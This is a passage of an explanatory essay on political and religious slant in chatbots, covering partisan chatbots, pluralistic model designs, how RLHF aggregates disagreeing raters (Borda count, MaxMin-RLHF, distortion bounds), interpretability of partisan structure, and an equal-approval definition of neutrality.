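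Rozado meant RightWingGPT as a warning. He recommended that AI systems stay largely neutral on questions that evidence cannot settle, such as abortion, and feared that partisan chatbots would attract people who wanted their opinions confirmed. He soon joined Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who runs the think tank Institute for Cultural Evolution, in a plan to show users a right-wing, a left-wing and a "depolarizing" answer together. In Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT*, McIntosh argues that showing people responsible versions of each position is better than "pretending there's no bias". Showing the answers together addresses Mill's worry, because anyone who reads one side's answer at least sees the other's.

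Rozado describes the three models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, on much larger collections of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Main published sources | Pieces of text | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million tokens |
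| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Scruton and Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million tokens |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million tokens |

In political quizzes, the first two models moved in the intended directions and DepolarizingGPT came closer to the centre. Rozado found that its answers were mostly moderate, so its score was not an average of strong left-wing and right-wing answers.

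DepolarizingGPT is still not neutral, because its approach to reconciling left and right came from one think tank and one author. All three models were also trained partly on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the purpose, so RightWingGPT's portrayal of conservatives came partly from a mainstream chatbot.

### Chatbots for conservatives, progressives and believers

The ecosystem of chatbots with different values has grown unevenly since 2023. Grok has the strongest political reputation of the big chatbots, although its measured slant varies from test to test. Brookings compared seven chatbots and classed Grok as mainstream. The two it classed as explicitly conservative were Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social.

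GIPPR, named after Ronald Reagan, was an earlier attempt by the makers of the Tusk web browser. They were open about its centre-right outlook, but their founder, Jeff Bermant, also promoted it as "a truthful AI chatbot". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because supporters of open labels want a chatbot to admit that its perspective is one of several, while a company that thinks its rivals are lying would rather market its chatbot as truthful.

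LeftWingGPT is openly progressive, but Rozado made it for research. Progressives probably have less reason to build their own chatbots while most general ones already lean left. If people built new chatbots only because they were dissatisfied with the existing ones, users would be choosing between general chatbots with an unstated left lean and smaller ones with a stated right lean, which is not the open choice that supporters of this approach describe.

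Religious chatbots already have paying customers. Quartz describes Magisterium, an assistant that answers questions based on Catholic teaching. It is part of the prayer app Hallow, which costs $69.99 a year and has had more than 23 million downloads, though not everyone who downloaded the app will have used the assistant. Gloo, led by the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, makes a chatbot called Faith Assistant and a Christian model called Kallm. Text with Jesus, which has had hundreds of thousands of users, lets people ask an image of Christ theological questions. A newer product, Just Like Me, charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI-generated Jesus.

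An assistant that explains Church teaching is a reference work with a point of view, and users can check its answers against the official texts. But a chatbot presented as Jesus speaks with an authority that no newspaper claims. If it tells a parent to support school vouchers, the label "Christian" gives her little indication that a company chose its training material. For Just Like Me, that material was the King James Bible and unspecified sermons.

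Religious groups can also evaluate general chatbots instead of building their own. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, scores them on "theological reliability". Quartz reports that in one September evaluation, the Gospel Coalition flagged Claude for steering users away from Christianity and gave the top score to DeepSeek, from officially atheist China. Gloo built Kallm on DeepSeek. A chatbot can therefore suit a community fairly well without being designed for it. But the ranking applies one evangelical organisation's standards, and a Catholic or a liberal Protestant might rank the chatbots differently.

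Anthropic has tried a third approach, inviting religious leaders to advise on its general-purpose chatbot, Claude. It held one meeting for Christians and another for leaders from about ten traditions, including Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Sikhism, to discuss Claude's "moral formation". Such meetings might make Claude more considerate towards believers, but they don't give a Muslim family a chatbot that answers as a Muslim would.

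### Whether the labels fit

In autumn 2025, Brookings tested whether the openly political chatbots matched their labels. It gave them the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew Research Center quiz that sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". It asked each question three times in new conversations and entered the most frequent answer.

As its label suggested, Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both social and economic questions, and its answers to Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right. Asked in the quiz to rate the parties out of 100, Arya gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others either gave both 50 or didn't respond.

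Arya was also unreliable. When asked each question three times, it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions, and it garbled some answers, writing "ly agreeStrong" for "Strongly agree". Some of the inconsistencies may have been only between "agree" and "strongly agree", so Arya didn't necessarily change sides. But a parent who uses a conservative chatbot to learn what conservatives think about vouchers needs it to answer consistently.

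Truth Search did not match its label. It came out as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. It runs on Perplexity, a general AI search service, and Truth Social seemed to have changed little except the sources. The chatbot cited the same few outlets, mostly conservative, and the articles were often about something else. When asked about public money for broadcasters, it cited one article about broadcasting and others about Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on the January 6 riot and the Chinese Communist Party.

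A user who checked those sources would see conservative names beneath a liberal answer. With retrieval in particular, a chosen library may change what a chatbot cites without changing what it concludes. The test has the usual weaknesses of political quizzes, and both companies may have altered their chatbots since. It is still good evidence that a label or a list of sources cannot replace a test of the answers, so any rule about labels would need to be backed by such tests. Brookings itself opposes building partisan alternatives because it expects them to polarise people further.

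### Several outlooks inside one system

A single product can also contain several outlooks, as in the system that Shangbin Feng and colleagues describe in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). A large main model receives comments from six smaller "community models", which the researchers fine-tuned on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and social media. The main model can use these comments in three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished.

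For a question about vouchers, all six community models might write a comment, which the main model combines into one balanced answer. If the user asks for a conservative view, the main model picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that one. To imitate a population, it works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, and then averages the results:

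d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here d₁ to dₖ are the model's sets of probabilities after reading each of the k comments, and the weights w₁ to wₖ are the communities' shares of the population, which add up to 1. Suppose communities on the left, in the centre and on the right make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. If the model would favour vouchers with a probability of 20%, 50% and 80%, respectively, after reading their comments, the combined probability is 53%.

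A developer can add a model for a missing community instead of retraining the main model. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about African or Asian culture, the system's answers moved an average of 5 to 7% closer to surveys from the countries concerned. The main model can belong to another company if that company reveals the probabilities of the model's answers where the method needs them.

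On average, the system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values than the alternatives. But with ChatGPT as the main model and the six political community models, its answers included only about 29% of the values on the researchers' list. When it had to answer survey questions as supporters of a given party, it picked their most common answer 54% of the time, compared with 45.7% for ChatGPT alone. Partisan training text evidently helped, but the system is still a poor substitute for asking a party's supporters, because it failed to pick their most common answer nearly half the time.

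The main model also has a lot of influence over the final text. On average, the answer reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The main model showed no significant bias against comments from the left, centre or right, but a community still depends on it to pass on its view.

Consulting several models might not be worthwhile for every subject. *VITAL* (2025) tested the method on health questions and found that instructing one model to give a range of views worked better. The community models were trained on news and social media, so they may have learned too little about medicine. Running several models also makes a system slower and more complicated, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* points out.

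Free Systems proposes a simpler approach, a menu of "lenses". Its prototype first gives a neutral answer, using instructions adapted from those of Claude, OpenAI and Grok. The user can then request an answer to the same question from a political perspective, such as libertarian or MAGA. Each lens is just a different prompt to Google's Gemini, with a description of the outlook and some recommended reading.

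The essay suggests three ways to put this into an ordinary chatbot:

- The chatbot answers and then invites the user to see a partisan analysis. This hardly interrupts the conversation, but people may ignore the invitation.
- It shows answers from different sides next to each other. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read and somebody has to decide which sides to show.
- The user picks a perspective before starting. This is the most explicit choice, but it is a nuisance when most conversations aren't about politics, and people may forget what they picked.

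Letting users choose from a menu of perspectives addresses an objection to Thompson's plan. If a company guesses which prompt suits each user, the teacher who opposes vouchers may never learn that her brother gets a different answer. With a menu, she chooses a perspective and can see the others. Free Systems also doubts that models can guess well, since people who ask political questions may be undecided, angry or just testing the chatbot. The author, who discloses consulting income from Meta, presents the prototype as a rough illustration and has not yet tested whether users would become better informed.

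### Where the choice is narrower than it looks

A long menu of chatbots can hide a short list of suppliers:

| Chatbot or system | Stated outlook | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| RightWingGPT (2023) | Conservative | OpenAI's Davinci |
| Truth Search | Conservative | Perplexity |
| Text with Jesus | Christian | ChatGPT |
| Kallm | Christian | DeepSeek |
| Free Systems' prototype | Several political perspectives | Google's Gemini |
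| Community models in *Modular Pluralism* | Left, centre and right | Mistral-7B |

Arya's results show that a builder can move a chatbot far from the mainstream. The underlying model matters most on topics the builder hasn't covered. A Christian chatbot with an excellent library on the Trinity might answer a question about vouchers much as its base model would. If several religious chatbots share that model, they could all make the same error or omit the same argument, and a user who compared them would mistake this for independent agreement. A builder who rents a model from a company also depends on that company's rules and prices, which is part of LeCun's case for open models.

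Cost also limits the choice of chatbots. At Rozado's $300, almost any group could probably afford to fine-tune a model, but a good chatbot also needs plenty of suitable text, people to check its answers, and computers to run it every day. Feng and colleagues warn that collecting enough text from a community can be difficult, and that people who belong to several communities pose further problems. A large church can spread these costs over millions of members. A few thousand Quakers probably can't, and might have to make do with a system prompt. The market would then best serve the groups with the most money and the most published writing. A hateful fringe group could also build a community model, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to decide which outlooks to admit.

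Even a well-funded chatbot builder has to decide who speaks for a political tradition. The Free Systems essay suggests that AI companies could let political groups write their own perspectives, open a marketplace where anyone can contribute, or base each perspective on the published words of a well-known politician. A reader of the essay asked why the prototype's short menu had no social democrat, Green or old-school Republican, and suggested letting people describe their own position.

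Religious traditions pose the same problem, because official teaching and members' opinions can differ. A chatbot that answers from Church documents might tell a Catholic teacher that parents should have public support to choose a religious school. She may agree that this is Catholic teaching and still oppose vouchers. A chatbot trained on Catholics' survey answers would represent her better, but a bishop might object to calling it Catholic.

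## Whether opposed preferences can be combined in one training signal

A developer could recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of school vouchers and still end up with a slanted chatbot. RLHF needs one score for each answer, so the developer has to combine the judgements of people who want opposite things. The usual formula comes from statistics but works much like a voting rule, and it does not ensure that the balanced answer wins when the two sides are equal in number.

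### From comparisons to scores

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer wins about 73% of the time if it is one point ahead and about 95% if it is three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the formula.

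The formula does not account for who made each choice. If half the raters always prefer a pro-voucher answer and half always prefer an anti-voucher one, the totals look the same as if every rater had chosen at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but never reaches the reward model, such as a rater's politics. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count.

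The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. Voters rank the candidates, and on each ballot a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. For a chatbot, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the formula predicts each answer's average win rate exactly. The formula also predicts more wins for higher scores, so the answer with the highest average win rate must have the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow the Borda count only roughly.

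### Three answers and two groups

Suppose raters compare three answers to the voucher question. Answer A argues for vouchers, B is balanced, and C argues against them. Supporters of vouchers rank the answers A, B, C, and opponents rank them C, B, A.

If 60% of the raters are supporters, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C. B wins 40% against A and 60% against C, for an average of 50%. C averages 40%, so A, the majority's answer, gets the highest score.

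Its lead is small, because the fitted scores are only about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. But the next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the chatbot gives each answer with a probability in proportion to

old probability × e^(k × score)

where k sets how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot used to give each answer a third of the time and k is 10, it will now give A about 93% of the time. The 60% majority gets its way in nearly every conversation.

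With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, every answer wins half of its comparisons. Being everyone's second choice doesn't raise B's score, because for each rater who prefers B to A, another prefers A to B. All three scores are the same, so training doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each answer. If pretraining made it give C twice as often as A, it will continue to do so. Equal quotas therefore remove the raters' slant but not the model's. Reward models may also add a slant of their own, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of their values to the text they were first trained on.

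Real people don't choose so consistently, especially between answers they like almost equally. Suppose each group likes B nearly as much as its own answer, so it picks its own over B only 55% of the time, but it picks B over the opposing answer 80% of the time. If the groups are the same size, B beats A in 62.5% of comparisons, the average of 45% among supporters and 80% among opponents. B beats C just as often.

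The table shows average win rates. The rates for noisy choices are calculated assuming that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so each group picks its own answer over the opposing one 83% of the time.

| Answer | Firm choices, 60/40 | Firm choices, 50/50 | Noisy choices, 60/40 | Noisy choices, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for vouchers) | 60% | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| B (balanced) | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
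| C (against vouchers) | 40% | 50% | 39% | 44% |

When raters' choices are noisy, B wins even if most raters are supporters. A overtakes B only when supporters make up about 87% of raters.

B does well here only because both groups like it nearly as much as their own answer. Some people will see a balanced answer on vouchers as a failure to say what is obviously true. Suppose two groups of equal size each picked their own answer over B 80% of the time, and B over the opposing answer only 55% of the time. B would then win 37.5% of its comparisons and come last. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and on how much of that strength the data capture.

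Comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only when raters choose inconsistently. A voucher supporter who always picks A over B produces the same data whether she finds B slightly worse or insulting. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a rater takes to choose as another possible sign of strength. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what the combined ratings measure when several answers to a prompt are acceptable. A supporter who would be content with either A or B still has to vote against one of them.

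Developers often discard whatever information the ratings hold about the intensity of preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, many take the majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the scores. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, so a majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%. Ali and colleagues found that a majority vote loses much of the benefit of varied ratings, which fits this account.

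### How insincere votes and duplicate drafts change the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with firm choices and a 60/40 split, opponents of vouchers can expect A to win. If they pretend to like B better than C, B still wins 40% of its comparisons with A but wins all of those with C. Its average win rate rises to 70%, ahead of A's 60%, so the opponents get an answer they prefer to A.

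This result makes the chatbot more balanced, but supporters could put A back in front by pretending to like B least. The developer would then know less about what anyone thinks of the answers.

A still beats both other answers head to head when the opponents misreport, but it loses on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Whether it is a failure depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable answers over those a narrow majority likes best, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

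The drafts that raters see also affect the result. Suppose they see only A and C, and A wins by 60% to 40%. The developer then adds a clumsy paraphrase of C that everyone likes slightly less than C. C beats the paraphrase every time, so its average win rate rises to 70%, while A's stays at 60%. The minority's preferred answer now scores highest because the drafts include two versions of it. A left-leaning model would presumably write more drafts like C than like A, which could tilt the scores in this way even if the raters were perfectly representative of the public.

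Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives each draft less weight if many others resemble it. The developer has to define resemblance in advance, which is difficult in politics. Two answers against school vouchers, one from a teachers' union and one from a libertarian who wants no public money in schools, might share most of their words and still represent different sides.

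### Protecting the group that loses

The most direct way to keep a majority from deciding everything is to train for the least satisfied group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts raters into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the chatbot, it then finds the group that the current answers serve worst and updates the chatbot to raise that group's score.

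In the voucher example, suppose each group's reward model gives 2 points to the answer that group prefers, 1 to B and 0 to the opposing answer. If the chatbot is trained for the worst-off group, B is the best single answer whatever the groups' sizes, because A and C each leave one group with 0. But a chatbot that gave A half the time and C half the time would also average 1 point for each group. The training therefore favours a balanced answer over this mix only if both groups rate B above 1 point.

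Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must serve a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. In their experiments, they trained one on the pooled choices of two groups and tested how often it predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
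|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model less accurate than chance at predicting the minority's preferences. The researchers then trained chatbots and measured how often each group's preferences favoured the trained chatbot's answers over the starting model's. When they pooled the two groups' feedback at a ratio of 10:1, the figure was 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. Training for the worst-off group instead raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%.

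This is encouraging, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. The groups also differed over style rather than politics. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Those preferences are compatible because a review can be both short and positive, whereas an answer can't argue both for and against vouchers with equal conviction.

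Training for the worst-off group ignores the size of each group, so a group with 5% of the raters can block an answer that the other 95% love. Because the method also compares scores between groups, a group that is hard to please could dominate the training. As with equal weighting, somebody has to decide how many groups to look for.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less drastic change. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. On vouchers, answers A and C would ideally get wide ranges, because some people love those answers and others hate them, while B would get a narrow one. A cautious developer could then reward each answer by the low end of its range, which would favour B.

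They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. When the researchers used the low end of the range in one version of their method, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The test shows that a reward model can detect two conflicting standards without labels for which one each rater used, but not that it can detect conflicting political standards.

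For vouchers, the method fails when a developer with equal quotas would need it most. If every pair of answers splits the raters 50/50, equal average scores fit the data perfectly, however wide or narrow the ranges are. The developer then can't tell from the reward model that A and C divide people and B doesn't. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can never distinguish a population that doesn't care from one evenly split between strong views. Two can be enough under certain assumptions. If the raters who pick A over B are also the ones who pick B over C, the developer can see that there are two sides.

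A developer who penalises answers that divide raters also loses some useful ones. For example, an accurate report of poor exam results among pupils using school vouchers might divide raters as much as a slanted one.

### What a fair rule should guarantee

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should learn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, when deciding whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies. Social choice theorists often start with axioms, conditions that any acceptable voting rule should meet, and then look for a rule that meets them.

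In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair of answers, the scores follow that ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model meets the first axiom if it can give each answer any score, because the Borda count does. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate scores from features that many answers share. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate both axioms when the reward model simply adds up weighted features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the most influential ones can reverse a unanimous preference. For example,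 supporters and opponents of vouchers might all prefer an answer that cites its sources, and the reward model could still score it below the same answer without citations.

Ge and colleagues design a rule that meets both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule and never reverses a unanimous preference. Like other rules of that kind, it does not account for the size of a majority. It also assumes complete rankings from every rater, although Ge and colleagues do not think this is a fundamental limit. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that works with partial preferences and breaks the axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training. The algorithm covers only the simple type of reward model, and running it efficiently on large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

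The axioms do not require political balance. With a 60/40 split and firm choices, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so pairwise majority consistency requires A to come first. With a 50/50 split there is no majority, so the axiom does not require any particular ranking. A developer who wants the balanced answer to win needs a different principle, such as concern for the worst-off group.

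### When a few people care a great deal

Even if a developer gives up on balance and aims only to please people as much as possible on average, pooled comparisons can't guarantee that result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a chatbot could achieve to the average that a training method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 2 means people may get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

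Suppose a fifth of raters are parents of disabled children, and one version of an answer about vouchers explains a special grant for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, this version is worth 1 to those parents and 0 to everyone else. A second version uses the space for general information, which is worth 0 to the parents and 0.1 to everyone else. If raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with these values multiplied by 5, the parents pick the first version 99% of the time and the others pick the second 62% of the time. Overall, the two versions almost tie, yet average satisfaction is 0.20 with the first and only 0.08 with the second. No method can determine which version is better from a tie alone.

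Gölz and colleagues use a case like this to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, the value in the example, this comes to about 2.5. For pooled RLHF without limits on how far the chatbot may change, the worst case is larger but no more than the square of this figure, or about 6.4. In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to its starting point. The worst case can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs raters see.

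An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee with or without that limit. The developer trains the chatbot against rival versions of itself, without giving each answer a score, until no rival would produce answers that raters prefer on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes the link between this method and an older voting rule, maximal lotteries, whose result can be a random mix of options. If majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the chatbot gives each answer some of the time, so two parents with the same question may get different answers by chance.

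These mathematical limits describe the worst case, and nobody knows how close real chatbots come to them. A better guarantee about average satisfaction also does not guarantee neutrality. In the 60/40 example with firm choices, Nash learning with no limit on how far the model can change gives A every time, because A beats every alternative.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid the conflict by training one chatbot to answer each user according to the groups they belong to, which can overlap. Their method extends Nash learning's worst-case guarantee to every group, measured against the best that a fixed policy could offer that group. At β = 5, a group might therefore still get only about 40% of that best. The guarantee comes close to the best only for groups whose members largely share a favourite answer. In a test with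 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Giving people different answers does no harm when they are choosing coffee, but a teacher and her brother who get opposite answers on vouchers no longer share an account of the dispute.

Applied to the voucher example, the methods pick these answers:

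| Method | Firm choices, 60/40 | Firm choices, 50/50 | Noisy choices, 50/50 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry scores | A | Tie | B | Intensity, when choices are firm |
| Majority vote on each pair | A | Tie | B | The size of majorities |
| Worst-off group | B | B | B | The size of groups |
| Nash learning | A | Any mix | B | A fixed answer, when majorities conflict |
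| Different answers for each group | A or C | A or C | A or C | A shared answer |

Only the worst-off rule picks the balanced answer in all three cases. With firm choices and a 60/40 split, the Habermas Machine's voting rule would do no better than pooled scores, because A beats both other answers. In the earlier five-person example, the compromise won because the participants didn't divide into two exactly opposed camps.

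### Whether training removes slant or covers it

Even if training makes a chatbot's answers balanced, the political patterns it learned from its training text may remain in the model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for these patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Meta publishes a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an Instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

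Tam relied on earlier work that had fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to the Instruct version. A simple statistical test could distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets by the internal activity at one of the model's 32 layers. Given one tweet from each party, the test ranked them correctly 93.5% of the time. It defines a direction inside the model, and any text's partisan score is its position along that direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

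Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", along with some on science and everyday subjects. The base version's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235, while the Instruct version's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base version wrote that abortion access was "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The Instruct version wrote arguments on both sides of the abortion question and explained what Medicare for All was.

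The Instruct version's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers did not favour Republicans. Tam attributes about two thirds of that score to a constant from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest came from a feature linked to formal, numbered lists, a style more common in the Republican tweets. An internal score can therefore reflect a text's style as well as its politics.

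Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Five corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. Some of these were active on a few of the 84 sentences in the base version, but none was active on any of them in the Instruct version. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base version's output called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version's output still described them neutrally.

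Tam concludes that RLHF leaves partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to what the model writes. However, the earlier work gives good evidence that the connection isn't completely cut and that this model can still produce slanted text after training. Pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text and even reversed the model's positions.

The evidence that training compressed a partisan signal is weaker, because the direction comes from the Instruct version, and Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base version's scores along it can't be read as partisan. Showing how the base version's political structure changed would require a separate test built on that version. The comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of learning to follow instructions, and it covers only one small model, last updated in 2024. Tam did not vary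 the raters, so the study can't show whether politically balanced feedback would leave less partisan structure.

Keeping some of that structure is also useful, because a chatbot has to distinguish conservative from liberal arguments about vouchers to write a speech for either side, or a balanced answer that both would recognise. But it might use the same knowledge to slant an answer without being asked. Tam suggests that this could happen when a long conversation reveals the user's politics, but did not test it. The Princeton audit found that ChatGPT leaned slightly towards users' own parties when it could draw on its memory of them. That would fit Tam's explanation, though the audit examined only the answers. A developer could test it by asking a chatbot about vouchers at the end of long conversations with a liberal teacher and a conservative parent, then comparing the replies and, in an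 open model, the internal activity behind them.

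## Whether one answer can satisfy people who disagree

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can score a balanced answer too low, even if supporters and opponents of school vouchers would both accept it, because the two sides' choices cancel out. Researchers can avoid this by asking each side separately whether it approves of an answer. Stray and colleagues used this idea to define neutrality as "maximum equal approval" and tested the definition on thousands of Americans. Conservatives and liberals approved almost equally of answers that gave each side one paragraph, and not much less than they approved of answers that agreed with them.

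### Maximum equal approval

The definition picks one answer from a set of candidates in three steps:

1. People on each side of the issue rate the candidates, which gives every answer two approval scores between 0 and 1, s₁ and s₂.
2. The researcher drops any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
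3. From the frontier, the researcher picks the answer with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose five answers to the voucher question receive these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | On the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for vouchers | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Argues against vouchers | 0.45 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.68 | Yes | 0.02 |
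| Balanced but full of jargon | 0.60 | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 0 |

The refusal and the jargon have no gap, so either could be chosen if the gap were the only criterion. The second step removes them because both sides prefer the clear, balanced answer.

Researchers could also measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores or by the score of the less satisfied side. In theory, all these measures lead to the same answer. If small changes of wording shift approval slightly, the frontier is a continuous line from answers that supporters prefer to answers that opponents prefer, and it crosses the point of equal approval exactly once. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so the measures can disagree. If the frontier consisted of one answer with scores of 0.70 and 0.60 and another with 0.62 and 0.75, the first would have the smaller gap, but the second would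 have a slightly higher score from its less satisfied side.

Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly with an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would support or oppose vouchers would have no reason to prefer an answer tilted either way. One objection is that treating a powerful side and a weak side alike preserves the powerful side's advantage. The researchers reply that equal approval already gives a small group more weight than its size would, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The first reply doesn't apply when the weaker side is the majority. The researchers also accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

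Equal scores mean equal treatment only if both sides use the rating scale the same way. If conservatives distrusted AI and marked every answer down, an answer would have to lean their way to get the same score from both sides.

The definition extends to three or more sides if the researcher replaces the gap with another suitable measure, such as the difference between the most and least satisfied groups. Choosing the sides is harder, and Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that represents people rather than ideas. If an answer has room for k sides, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With room for four sides, a group needs at least 25% of the public for a guaranteed place. The 5% in the earlier example who want the state to stop paying for schools would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for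 at least 20 sides.

### What 7,434 Americans thought of the answers

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built PARETO, a dataset covering 20 divisive US issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They used a standard survey question to define the two sides of each issue, so a Democrat who favours vouchers counted as a supporter. This mattered because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

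The researchers collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. In one, a parent of disabled children said private schools largely ignored them and asked why such parents would ever support vouchers. For each of the 200 prompts, they generated eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for the policy, one against it and a balanced one. To make the balanced answer, it shortened the two partisan answers to one paragraph each, added an opening and ended with the trade-offs.

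The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, giving 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored as 0 for "strongly disagree", 0.5 for "neither agree nor disagree", 0.75 for "agree" and 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.70 means that the average rating was just short of "agree", not that 70% of people approved.

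| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Closest to equal approval on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
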